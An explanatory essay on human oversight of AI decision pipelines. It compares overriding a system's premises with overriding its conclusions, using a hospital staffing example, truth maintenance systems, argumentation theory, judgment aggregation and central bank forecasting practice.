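# Overriding premises versus overriding conclusions in human-AI decision pipelines

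## What does it mean to override a premise or a conclusion?

In a human-AI decision pipeline, an AI system turns information into a recommendation, and people decide whether to act on it. Hospitals can use such a pipeline to plan staffing, banks to estimate losses on loans, and warehouses to decide when to reorder stock. Normally a person or body in the organisation, called the overseer, has the authority to change or reject the recommendation.

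An overseer who disagrees with a recommendation can override either a premise or the conclusion. A premise override changes a fact, forecast, assumption or instruction that the system uses, and the system then computes a new recommendation. A conclusion override changes or rejects the final recommendation and leaves the premises unchanged. Both can produce the same final figure, but they differ in their effects on the rest of the plan and in what a later reader can infer from the record.

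### The pipeline

The steps are, in order, data, assumptions, a model or reasoning, a recommendation and an action. Data are observations, such as last winter's admissions to a hospital. Assumptions are values or rules that somebody chose or estimated, such as how many patients one nurse can look after. The model is the procedure that combines them. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates, and they attribute part of its risk to the assumptions behind it. In a system built on a language model, a chain of written reasoning may take the place of the formula, and the premises include the instructions and documents that people give it. The model or reasoning produces a recommendation, and then a person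 or another program acts.

An older scheme for automation in general, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), sorts the functions a machine can take over into information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. It has no separate stage for assumptions, which need one here because an overseer can accept all the data and still dispute an assumption.

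### A hospital plans for next week

Suppose an AI system forecasts 200 hospital admissions, assumes 5 patients per nurse and 1.2 beds per admission, and recommends 40 nurses and 240 beds. These numbers are invented and the calculation is much simpler than real rostering, but hospitals do use AI to forecast admissions. NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions* describes a tool that forecasts emergency admissions three weeks ahead and is about twice as accurate as a baseline model. According to Digital Health's *NHS hospitals using FDP AI tool to predict A&E demand*, 50 NHS organisations use it each month, and its training data include temperature forecasts, past admissions and the busier days of the week.

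The rest of the example is two lines of arithmetic:

nurses = admissions ÷ patients per nurse

beds = admissions × beds per admission

Now the overseer hears of an outbreak nearby and expects it to add 10% to admissions. She can change the forecast to 220 and let the system recompute the nurse figure, or she can change the nurse figure to 44 directly.

| | Admissions | Patients per nurse | Beds per admission | Nurses | Beds |
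|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recommendation | 200 | 5 | 1.2 | 40 | 240 |
| Premise override (10% more admissions) | 220 | 5 | 1.2 | 44 | 264 |
| Conclusion override (44 nurses typed in) | 200 | 5 | 1.2 | 44 | 240 |

The nurse figure comes out the same. The bed figure does not, because nothing told the system that more patients were coming.

A second difference is that a reader who finds 44 in the nurse field cannot tell what the overseer believed. The figure fits 220 admissions at 5 patients per nurse, and it also fits 200 admissions at about 4.55, which an overseer might choose if she expected the usual number of patients but thought they would be sicker. Many other combinations fit too. The unedited bed figure is also misleading. At 1.2 beds per admission, 240 beds implies 200 admissions, so a careful reader would probably infer that the overseer had changed her mind about workload.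 If the reader knew about the outbreak and assumed 220 admissions, the same 240 beds would imply about 1.09 beds per admission, a ratio that nobody in the hospital had proposed.

Working backwards like this gives the implied premises, which are the premise changes that would have produced the conclusion the overseer wants. As the example shows, there may be many sets of them. A note beside the number ("outbreak, expect 10% more") would show which set she had in mind, though it would not move the beds. A premise override needs a note too, because someone who finds 220 in the admissions field can tell that the overseer expected 20 more patients, but not why.

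Recomputation, in the strict sense, means running the system again on the changed premises with everything else held fixed. Because nothing else changes, the hospital can attribute the extra 4 nurses and 24 beds to the outbreak. But if outbreak patients stay longer than others, the ratio of 1.2 beds per admission is also wrong, and the new run still uses it to calculate the number of beds. Holding everything else fixed is also harder for a system that can give different answers to identical inputs than for two lines of arithmetic.

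Premises also differ in who may change them. The example's figure of 5 patients per nurse, which looks like an estimate, is a legal limit on some wards in California. The American Nurses Association's *Staffing Legislation Landscape Report* gives the state's minimum ratio as one nurse to 5 patients in medical-surgical units and one to 2 in intensive care. An overseer there could plan for 4.55 patients per nurse on a medical-surgical ward, but not for 6, even if she were sure the nurses would cope.

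### Changing the model and stopping the system

Neither kind of override alters the system itself, so the next case is handled as usual. If the overseer enters 220 for this week, next week's run still starts from the ordinary forecast and ratios. Having the forecasting model retrained on outbreak data would instead affect every later week. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) makes the same distinction between a temporary intervention and a permanent reconfiguration. In its example of an office coffee machine, turning the knob for one cup is an intervention, but it becomes a reconfiguration if the next person in the queue also gets the new setting.

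Another of Herrmann's examples includes several of these acts. A maintenance system warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. The plant operator can ignore the warning, which is a conclusion override. She can raise the threshold at which fluctuations count as a defect, for this pump and this occasion, which is a premise override. She can then test the higher threshold on old cases in which the pump did fail, to see whether the system would still have caught them. If she made the new threshold permanent, she would be reconfiguring the system.

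Herrmann arranges interventions in six levels, and for decisions about single cases the lower three roughly match the distinction between overriding a conclusion and overriding a premise. Levels 1 and 2 cover rejecting or modifying a decision, and level 3 covers changing data, thresholds or rules for the current case. The match is only rough because the levels rank interventions by the mental effort they demand. One level 2 example is a user entering data about an emergency into a warehouse system, which is a premise override by the definitions used here, however little effort it takes. Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of planning and did not test it on users.

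A stop button halts the production of recommendations, while a conclusion override replaces or discards one of them and leaves the system running. The difference matters in practice because people forget to restart systems they have stopped. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off a brake assistant that brakes too readily near motorway access roads and then sometimes fail to switch it back on. The EU's AI Act also separates the two powers. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, one point covers disregarding, overriding or reversing a high-risk system's output, and the next covers intervening in its operation or halting it.

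*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, separates real-time oversight, in which people halt, modify or override single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. Its definition of intervention mentions correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning. It does not mention changing one input for one case and running the system again, so premise overrides are easy to miss when oversight is divided this way.

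### Borderline cases

Most pipelines contain more than one calculation, and the result of one is an input to the next. The figure of 200 admissions is a premise of the staffing calculation, but it is also the conclusion of a forecasting model that used temperatures and past admissions. An overseer who changes 200 to 220 therefore overrides both the forecasting model's conclusion and a premise of the staffing plan.

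Some AI systems are built around this double role. A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. Detectors first predict features that a person can recognise, and a second model predicts the label from those features. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a detector wrongly reports dots on an image of unmarked skin. The user sets that feature to "absent", and the second model uses the corrected value. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that experts can improve predictions this way without retraining. In the version that paper uses, the second model takes a continuous score but the expert has only a yes or a no, so the correction replaces the detector's score with one from near the top or bottom of the range that occurred in training.

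Whether an edit counts as a premise override depends on the step being considered. It is useful to classify the edit relative to the disputed recommendation. If the system computes that recommendation from the edited value, the edit is a premise override, even if an earlier step produced the value. Anything upstream of the edit stays the same.

Economic modellers also use add factors. An add factor is a number that a forecaster adds to one equation of a model to shift its result, after which the rest of the model recomputes. The equation y = f(x) becomes y = f(x) + a, where a is the add factor. *Using Add Factors*, part of the manual for the widely used modelling package EViews, describes an add factor as "just an extra exogenous variable", meaning one whose value comes from outside the model. That description makes it sound like a premise, but its immediate effect is to change the equation's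 result.

The hospital example shows that the answer depends on which equation receives the add factor. Adding 20 to the admissions equation leads the system to recommend 44 nurses and 264 beds, exactly as with a premise override. Adding 4 to the nurse equation also gives 44 nurses but leaves beds at 240, because beds do not depend on nurses. For this plan, an add factor on the last equation in the line is therefore a conclusion override. If the hospital also computed a wage bill from the number of nurses, the same 4 would change the wage bill and so would be a premise override for that calculation.

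An add factor also behaves differently from a typed-in replacement when the underlying forecast changes. EViews' *Specifying Scenarios* explains that a user can "exclude" a variable that the model normally calculates; the software then drops that variable's equation and uses the stored value. Suppose the overseer fixes admissions at 220 this way, and a cold snap then raises the underlying forecast from 200 to 210. Her figure stays at 220. If she had used an add factor of 20 instead, the equation would still run and her figure would rise to 230. Which method she wants depends on whether she meant "220 patients" or "20 more than the model forecasts", and both give 220 on the day she makes the change.

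EViews can also run the procedure in reverse. The user sets a target for a variable, and the software finds the add factor that makes the model hit it. For a target of 44 nurses, it would return 20 if the add factor is in the admissions equation and 4 if it is in the nurse equation. In the first case, the change is mechanically a premise override, although the overseer started from the conclusion.

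Banks set aside money, called provisions, to cover loans that may go bad. The accounting standard for provisions, IFRS 9, does not define the adjustments that managers make to the modelled figure. *Overlays and in-model adjustments* (McCaul and Walter, 2023) reports two definitions that bank supervisors used in a review of bank practice. An overlay is made only after the model has run, while an in-model adjustment is made inside the model, before or during the run. These correspond roughly to conclusion and premise overrides, respectively. But the supervisors' list of in-model adjustments includes ad hoc changes to the model or its calibration as well as changes to inputs and parameters, so the category is wider than premise overrides and includes some of what Herrmann would call reconfiguration.

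### Four standards of comparison

We can compare the two kinds of override by four standards. One is traceability, which is how well a later reader can reconstruct who changed what, why, and with what effect. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* calls for traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries.

A final decision is consistent if it agrees with the stated premises, related decisions and decisions in similar cases. For the hospital, that means checking whether a staffing level of 44 nurses fits the admissions forecast, the bed plan and what the overseer decided the last time an outbreak threatened.

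Accountability means that an identifiable person must answer for the decision, and that there is evidence this person made it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify her conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge her, and she may face consequences. The forum for a staffing decision might be the hospital's board or, after a death, a coroner.

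Manipulation risk is how easily someone can use an override to get a result they want while presenting it as a judgement. A manager who wants four more nurses for reasons unrelated to patients can type 44 into the nurse field, or can claim there is an outbreak and type 220 into the admissions field.

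## What happens to consistency when only the conclusion changes?

After the overseer types 44 into the nurse field, the hospital's plan contains four statements that cannot all be true: the hospital expects 200 admissions, it allows 5 patients per nurse, the number of nurses needed is admissions divided by patients per nurse, and the hospital needs 44 nurses. The first three imply 40 nurses, so anyone who insists on 44 has to give up at least one of those three statements.

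If premises A and B together entail C, then someone who rejects C is committed to at least one of the premises being false, but logic alone cannot identify which. With three premises, rejecting the conclusion is compatible with all seven combinations of truth values in which at least one premise is false.

*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken's tutorial on a formal theory of argument, has an example that shows how people usually resolve this inconsistency. John was in Holland Park this morning, and Holland Park is in London, so John was in London. Then a witness reports meeting him in Amsterdam at about the same time. Nobody can consistently accept both premises and deny the conclusion, so the report has to count against one of the premises. It clearly counts against the premise that John was in Holland Park, because the park's location is not in doubt.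 A staffing plan seldom contains a premise that secure, so it is harder to tell which one to reject.

Overriding only the conclusion leaves a conflict in the plan that overriding the premise would have removed. For example, the kitchen still orders meals for 200 patients, even if the overseer no longer believes that figure.

### Recording what each belief rests on

AI researchers met this problem decades ago in programs that reason from assumptions and later have to retract some of them. Jon Doyle's answer, published in 1979, was the truth maintenance system, a component that works alongside the reasoning program. *An Assumption-Based TMS* (De Kleer, 1986) describes a problem solver that draws inferences and a truth maintenance system that records them.

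Doyle's system stores each belief with its justifications, which are the other beliefs used to derive it. A belief is "in" as long as at least one of its justifications holds. When someone retracts an assumption, the system follows the stored links and marks as "out" every belief that has lost its last justification.

Suppose the hospital's software worked this way, and the overseer had entered the outbreak as an assumption that adds 10% to the usual forecast. The forecast of 220 admissions depends on that assumption, and the 44 nurses and 264 beds depend on the forecast. Two days later, laboratory tests rule the outbreak out. She retracts the assumption, the software withdraws all three figures, and the plan returns to 40 nurses and 240 beds. Had she typed 44 by hand, that figure would depend only on her entry, and retracting the outbreak would not change it. The hospital would pay for four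 extra nurses until somebody remembered why they had been added.

Doyle's system also handles contradictions by tracing the conflicting beliefs back to their underlying assumptions and retracting one of those assumptions. The stored links show only which assumptions could be responsible, so choosing among them requires other information, such as a ranking of how firmly people hold each one.

De Kleer's version can postpone that choice. According to the course notes *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a Doyle-style system reasons with one current set of assumptions, while an assumption-based system can maintain several sets at once, even if they are incompatible. It labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that suffice to derive it. The figure of 44 nurses could be labelled with two sets, one containing the outbreak and 5 patients per nurse, the other the ordinary forecast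 and 4.55 patients per nurse. If the overseer simply rejects 40, the system can store the set that produced it (the ordinary forecast, 5 patients per nurse and the division rule) as a "nogood", a set whose members cannot all hold. That would accurately record a conclusion override by an overseer who does not know where the fault lies, because it marks at least one of the three as wrong without specifying which.

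### Objections to a premise, an inference or a conclusion

So far the step from premises to conclusion has been beyond dispute, as it is in arithmetic. In practice, the rule "divide admissions by 5" usually gives enough nurses, but not always. The philosopher John Pollock built a theory of such defeasible reasoning, in which premises create a presumption for a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Prakken and Horty recount in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* that Pollock distinguished in 1970 between two ways of defeating an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason for a conflicting conclusion, while an undercutting defeater attacks the link between the premises and the conclusion without supporting a rival conclusion. Pollock's favourite example of undercutting was an object that looks red under a red light. The light removes the reason for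 thinking the object is red, but the object may still be red.

Later theories of structured argumentation, such as ASPIC+, add attacks on premises, which *Argumentation theory* (Vesic and Doder, 2024) calls undermining. Some AI tools now present their reasoning so that users can attack its premises. An overseer's reasons for disagreeing with 40 nurses fall into the same categories.

| The overseer's reason | What it attacks | What she can edit |
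|---|---|---|
| An outbreak will add 10% to admissions | A premise | The forecast, followed by recomputation |
| The hospital moves to a new building next week, and nobody has tried the staffing rule there | The inference | The rule for that week, if the system exposes it; otherwise she can only set the recommendation aside |
| In every similar week with 40 nurses, the hospital had to cancel operations | The conclusion | The nurse figure |

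The move to a new building gives her a reason to distrust 40, but it doesn't support 44 in particular. If she enters 44 anyway, she needs another reason, and the record should include it.

A rebutting reason has a different weakness, which is that the argument it attacks can defeat it in return. In an example from Prakken and Horty, one argument is that Tweety, a penguin, can fly because most birds can, and another is that Tweety cannot fly because most penguins cannot. These two defeat each other. A third argument, that statistics about birds in general do not apply to penguins, defeats the first without being defeated in return. An overseer who can offer only a rival conclusion is limited to the second kind of argument. Pollock's later systems break such ties by comparing the strength of the two sides. In a hospital, the overseer's authority breaks them, even though it is not evidence that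 she is right.

Some logicians would reduce all three categories to one by adding a premise such as "next week is a normal week" and treating every objection as an attack on it. Every conclusion override would then become a premise override. Modgil and Prakken resist this translation, partly because others have argued that it leads to counterintuitive results, and partly because people do jump to conclusions that they may have to withdraw. The translation also has little practical use for an overseer. If she changes "normal week" from yes to no, the software has nothing new to compute with, and she still has to supply the number of nurses herself.

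### Rejecting a result without knowing which premise is wrong

The best defence of conclusion overrides is that a person can have good grounds for rejecting a result without being able to name the faulty premise. A head nurse who has watched 40 nurses struggle through several similar weeks has evidence against the result, but she may have none about whether the forecast was too low, the patients were sicker than usual or the rule ignored the time nurses spend on paperwork.

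She can also be fairly sure of every premise and still doubt the result. If a plan rests on ten independent premises and she gives each a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. She would be right to accept each premise if asked about it separately, and right to suspect that something in the plan is wrong. (The calculation gives her a reason to doubt the plan but not a better number, since a false premise can still lead to a true conclusion. For the better number she needs her memory of past weeks.)

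Requiring her to name a premise could make the result worse. Suppose she needs more nurses because patients are sicker than usual, but she guesses that the forecast is too low. She enters 220, and the system recommends the 44 nurses she wanted along with 24 beds that nobody needs. A conclusion override would have changed only the number of nurses, the one figure she knew something about, but it would have left the faulty premise in place.

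### Three overseers and two questions

A committee can be inconsistent even when every member is consistent. Suppose three overseers agree that the hospital should bring in more staff exactly when an outbreak is coming and the current staff could not cope with it, but they disagree about the facts.

| | An outbreak is coming | Current staff could not cope with one | Bring in more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
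| Overseer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overseer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Overseer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the standard example of the doctrinal paradox, a court must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge sees a valid contract but no breach, another sees a breach but no valid contract, and the third sees both. A majority therefore accepts each premise, but a majority rejects the conclusion that the defendant is liable. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, call this the doctrinal paradox because it arises when judges apply legal doctrine.

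List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, treat it as a more general "discursive dilemma" and give a case in which the members are unanimous about the conclusion. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so nobody wants to give up the rise, yet two of the three accept each premise. The votes can also be spread over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to spend more on defence in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A hospital committee that overrides one figure a week could end up in the same position.

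Changing the voting rule does not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit proved that when a group judges two propositions and their conjunction, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of individually consistent views, give all members equal weight, decide every proposition by the same rule using only the votes on that proposition, and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

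A committee therefore has to relax a requirement. In premise-based voting, the members vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the results, so the hospital brings in more staff. In conclusion-based voting, they vote only on the conclusion, so the hospital does not bring in more staff. List and Pettit also mention keeping the majority's conclusion and dropping a premise that the majority accepts.

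For a committee, voting on the premises corresponds to a premise override, and voting on the conclusion corresponds to a conclusion override. Suppose an AI system assumed that an outbreak was coming and that the staff could not cope, and so recommended more staff. The committee votes on the conclusion and rejects it two to one. A later reader will find no set of premises behind this decision that the committee would endorse, because the committee would have to deny a premise that two of its three members accept to justify the rejection. By contrast, a single overseer who overrides the conclusion by entering a number has beliefs that the reader might recover by asking her.

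Kornhauser and Sager hold that neither procedure is always better. They propose that judges who face the paradox first discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more, and then take a "metavote" on which procedure to use. But members who already know which outcome each procedure would produce can use the metavote to pick the outcome. Overseers 2 and 3 would choose conclusion-based voting and get the result they wanted. A committee could avoid this by choosing the procedure before it sees any cases.

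For some decisions, the members' reasons should not count. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes three friends choosing a restaurant. Two of them want the bistro, one for its food and the other because it is close. If the friends voted first on whether food quality should decide and then on which restaurant has the better food, they would end up at the rib restaurant that only one of them wants. Kornhauser and Sager find it bizarre to overrule the majority on such grounds, because people are the final authority on their own preferences. An overseer, however, can be wrong about whether an outbreak is coming. By this reasoning, a committee choosing between two rotas that staff like for different reasons needs only the votes on the rotas themselves, while a committee forecasting an outbreak has some reason to consider its members' reasons too.

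### Which vote is right more often?

If the question has a correct answer, we can compare the procedures by how often they reach it. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) does this using an extension of Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is right more often than any one of them, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

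A shorter version, Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument*, sets out the model. An odd number of voters, n, judge two premises honestly. Each voter has the same chance p of being right about each premise, and each premise has the same prior chance q of being true. The chance M that a majority is right about one premise is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of the chance that exactly k voters are right:

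M = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Premise-based voting gets both premises right with probability M². For conclusion-based voting to be right for the right reasons, most voters must be right about both premises, so p² replaces p in the formula. Premise-based voting always does better by this measure, because whenever most voters are right about both premises, a majority is right about each, but the reverse does not hold. With three voters who are right 70% of the time, the chances are 61% for premise-based voting and 49% for conclusion-based voting.

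The result changes when only the final answer matters. Putting 70% into the formulas again gives these chances of a correct decision:

| Voters | Prior chance that each premise is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| 3 | 20% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| 11 | 50% | 92.5% | 86.1% |

Conclusion-based voting can score higher when there are few voters, their competence is low and the premises are unlikely to be true, because mistakes can cancel out. If an outbreak is coming but the staff could cope, an overseer who gets both facts wrong still votes correctly against more staff. When both premises are true, no mistake helps, and three voters call in the extra staff 61% of the time by premise-based voting and 49% of the time by conclusion-based voting. Conclusion-based voting scores better in the second row because it produces a "no" more often, and "no"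 is usually right in that situation. If a missed outbreak is worse for the hospital than a few idle nurses, the higher score is a poor reason to choose conclusion-based voting. Bovens and Rabinowicz list how bad the different errors are among the questions that their model leaves open.

The assumption that voters judge independently may also not hold in a human-AI pipeline. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the jury theorem still holds when opinion leaders have some influence, provided that it is not overwhelming. An AI recommendation that every overseer has read before voting could influence them as an opinion leader would, and the percentages above would then overstate the benefit of adding members. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) generalised the model and also favoured premise-based voting when the group must get both its reasons and its decision right.

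De Clippel and Eliaz (2015), in *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation*, drop another assumption, that members vote honestly. They study members who vote strategically but share the goal of a correct decision, and they look at equilibria, in which no member could improve the expected result by changing only her own vote. Premise-based voting can reproduce the decisions of any equilibrium of conclusion-based voting in which all members follow the same strategy, and it can sometimes do better.

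An example in the working version, de Clippel and Eliaz (2013), shows where the gain comes from. Three members should act if at least two of three premises are true. In the most likely state, exactly two are true, and each member has a 50% chance of noticing only one of them. A member who noticed only one would vote against acting if she followed her own evidence, even though the group's combined observations may establish both. Honest votes on the premises pool these observations and lead to a wrong decision 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best possible strategy for voting on the conclusion. A hospital committee would be in this position if one overseer had heard about the outbreak and another about the staff shortage. In large groups, the advantage nearly always shrinks towards zero, because conclusion-based voting also becomes almost certain to be right.

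The proof that premise-based voting can copy conclusion-based voting creates a problem for traceability. Members who want to act all submit one agreed combination of premise votes, and members who do not want to act submit another. The ballots look like judgments about the premises but record only each member's view of the conclusion, so a later reader who took them at face value would learn nothing reliable about what the members believed about the premises.

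### Misreporting a premise to block a decision

Members may also disagree about what they want the committee to do. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) analyses a committee with the same pattern of votes as the table of overseers. Overseer 2 believes an outbreak is coming but thinks the current staff could cope, so she opposes bringing in more. If all three vote honestly on the premises, both pass and the hospital brings in more staff. If she instead votes "no" on the outbreak, that premise fails by two votes to one and the hospital brings in nobody. Overseer 3 could do the same by voting "no" on whether the staff would struggle.

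Under conclusion-based voting, neither of them has any reason to lie, because each can vote directly against more staff. Dietrich and List show that the procedure is immune to this kind of manipulation but produces no judgment on the premises. They also prove that this limitation is hard to avoid. For sets of connected questions like this one, suppose a procedure accepts every combination of consistent views, always gives complete and consistent answers, and lets the votes affect each answer. If nobody can manipulate it, it always adopts the judgments of one fixed member.

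Whether members use the opportunity depends on what they care about. If they care only about the final decision, Dietrich and List find that both procedures lead to the same decision once everyone votes strategically. In the hospital, overseers 2 and 3 would vote "no" on both premises, and the hospital would bring in no extra staff, just as if the committee had voted on the conclusion. But the minutes would record that the committee expects no outbreak, although two of its three members expect one. If the software then recomputed from that premise, the bed plan would be wrong too.

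Members who care about the premises themselves have no reason to misreport them, so premise-based voting is safe for them. Dietrich and List suggest that people might care about premises because of their further consequences, such as setting a precedent for later decisions. The bed plan is one such consequence. If overseer 2 wants enough beds for the outbreak she expects, denying the outbreak to save on nurses would defeat her purpose. She would have less to lose by misreporting a premise that affected only the nurse figure.

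Whoever drafts the ballot can influence the result without anyone lying. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that premise-based voting can give different answers depending on how far back in the reasoning the committee votes. Suppose overseer 1 expects an outbreak of flu, overseer 2 expects norovirus and overseer 3 expects neither. The proposition "an outbreak is coming" passes by two to one. If the committee instead votes on flu and norovirus separately, each fails by two to one, and the committee concludes that there will be no outbreak.

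## How do central banks put judgement into their models?

Several times a year, the staff of a central bank forecast inflation, output and unemployment, and a committee consults the forecast when it sets interest rates. Most of their models are systems of economic equations rather than AI. But a forecaster who disagrees with a model's result faces the same choice as the hospital's overseer, and central banks have had decades to develop ways to handle it. Their staff can edit a forecast at almost any point, from the first assumption to the final figure.

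### Changing an assumption, a variable or an equation

Suppose a model has only two equations, with every figure in per cent a year:

wage growth = 2 + 0.5 × last year's inflation + a

inflation = 0.6 × wage growth + 0.05 × oil price growth + b

The numbers are invented. The letters a and b are add factors, which start at zero. Inflation was 2% last year, and the forecasters assume that oil prices will rise by 4% a year. The model then predicts wage growth of 3% and inflation of 2% every year.

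Oil price growth is a conditioning assumption, a value that the forecast takes as given. Forecasters who expect oil to rise by 24% in the first year can enter that figure and recompute. In the recomputed forecast, inflation rises to 3% in the first year. Wages respond to that inflation a year later, which keeps inflation above 2% in the second year even though oil price growth has returned to 4%.

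Suppose instead that a survey of pay deals points to wage growth of 4% in both years. The model normally calculates wage growth, so the forecasters have to intervene in the calculation. They can exogenise the variable, which means replacing its equation with a fixed value, or they can set the add factor a to 1.

| Change | Wage growth, year 1 | Wage growth, year 2 | Inflation, year 1 | Inflation, year 2 |
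|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Oil price growth of 24% in year 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Wage growth fixed at 4% in both years | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| a = 1 in both years | 4.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| b = 1 in year 1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Fixing wage growth at a set figure (exogenising it) and adding 1 to the model's figure (an add factor) give the same result in the first year. The results differ in the second year because prices can still affect wages under the add factor, but not when wage growth is fixed. Economists call this effect of prices on wages a second-round effect. A forecaster who fixes wage growth therefore also assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that workers will not ask for higher pay when prices rise.

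The last row applies an add factor to inflation itself. This overrides a conclusion in the first year but a premise in the second, because next year's wages depend on this year's inflation. The results match the oil price change in every column, so a reader who has only the forecast cannot tell the two apart. The oil assumption would appear in a published list of assumptions, but only someone who inspected the equation would see b = 1.

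An add factor takes the place of an equation's error term, or residual. For past years, the add factor a is the part of wage growth that the equation failed to explain. For future years, the forecaster has to choose its value, which need not be zero. If the equation has underpredicted wage growth by 0.5 in each of the past three years, she may reasonably keep adding 0.5. It is then hard to say whether she has exercised judgement or just corrected the equation.

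### Imposing a result and solving for its causes

A forecaster can also start from the answer by choosing a path for inflation and having the software find the shocks, meaning unexpected changes in the model's variables, that would produce it. These shocks are a form of implied premise. If only one shock can vary, there is usually one solution, as when EViews solves for a single add factor. If several can vary, there are infinitely many solutions, and forecasters usually choose the one with the smallest shocks overall.

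To compare shocks of different kinds, we can measure each in standard deviations, so that a shock of 1 is an ordinary-sized surprise for that variable. Let ε be the list of shocks, d the change that the forecaster wants, and R the effect of a one-standard-deviation shock to each variable. In a linear model, the shocks must satisfy Rε = d. Minimising the sum of their squares gives

ε* = Rᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹d

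and the smallest possible sum of squares is dᵀ(RRᵀ)⁻¹d. If the shocks are independent and follow a normal distribution, the smallest set is also the most likely one, because the probability density of a set of shocks falls as its sum of squares rises.

In the hospital example, the overseer wants 44 nurses instead of 40. Suppose one standard deviation of admissions growth is 10 patients, which adds 2 nurses, and lowering patients per nurse by one standard deviation also adds about 2. Then R = (2, 2), d = 4 and RRᵀ = 8, so the formula returns a change of one standard deviation in each.

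| Implied premises | Admissions shock | Workload shock | Sum of squares | Beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 252 |
| More patients only | 2 | 0 | 4 | 264 |
| Fewer patients per nurse only | 0 | 2 | 4 | 240 |

Under a normal distribution, the two ordinary surprises in the first row are about 2.7 times as likely as the single large surprise in either of the other rows.

But the overseer wanted 44 nurses because of an outbreak, so the second row describes her view and the hospital needs 264 beds. The least-squares answer would leave it 12 beds short. The formula finds the most plausible explanation according to the model, without taking her reasons into account. It also gives the most weight to whichever premise usually has the most influence. If a standard deviation of admissions added 3 nurses and one of workload added 1, the formula would attribute 3.6 of the 4 extra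 nurses to admissions, whatever she believed. The calculation is therefore more useful for prompting a question to her ("do you expect more patients, sicker patients or both?") than for recording what she thought. If she answers that she expects only more patients, the software can hold the workload fixed and solve for admissions alone.

Beneš, Binning and Lees, in *Incorporating judgement with DSGE models* (2008), developed this approach for central banks. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model derives the behaviour of an economy from the choices of households and firms. Policymakers tend to state their judgement as a view about the result, such as higher inflation, and the information behind that view often has no obvious place in the model. Beneš and colleagues compute the most likely forecast under the model, assuming the policymakers are right about the result. They also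 propose an "implausibility index" that tracks the size and type of the policymakers' judgement, using the shocks needed to reproduce it.

In the hospital example, the sum of squares can serve as a simple index of implausibility. It is 2 for 4 extra nurses and 8 for 8 extra nurses, so doubling the request quadruples the index. A board could ask for a written explanation whenever the index passed some limit. A high score would mean that the overseer's figure was unusual by the standards of the model and its history, but not necessarily wrong. A new disease, for example, might justify a figure that nothing in the hospital's records would support.

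Beneš and colleagues applied their methods to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's long history of published forecasts. They could do this because the calculation needs only a model and a final forecast. An auditor could do the same with old conclusion overrides that have no recorded reason, although she would recover only the best explanation under the model.

### What European central banks do

The European System of Central Banks (ESCB) consists of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the EU. *The ESCB forecasting models* (Angelini, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of these institutions from the first half of 2024. Of the 24 that answered, 18 build their main forecast with a semi-structural model, which combines some economic theory with equations that fit past data closely. Four use a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model.

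All euro-area central banks use common assumptions from the ECB for oil prices, exchange rates, world demand and interest rates. Most feed them into their models as fixed inputs. Changing the assumed oil price is therefore a premise override that affects every country's forecast at once.

The national banks also have specialised models and experts whose forecasts may differ from those of the main model. To include these forecasts, 13 or 14 institutions use exogenising, 13 or 14 use add factors, and several use both. Users of DSGE models often enter their judgement as information about the shocks.

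At Germany's Bundesbank, separate experts forecast wages, house prices, inflation and public finances. The forecasters coordinating the exercise enter these results into the main model through its residuals, so that the other variables can respond. If the output shows that two experts' forecasts are inconsistent, the coordinators tell the experts, who revise their work, repeating this until the whole forecast is coherent. The model exposes the conflict, but people decide which forecast to change, much as the user of a truth maintenance system has to decide which assumption to retract.

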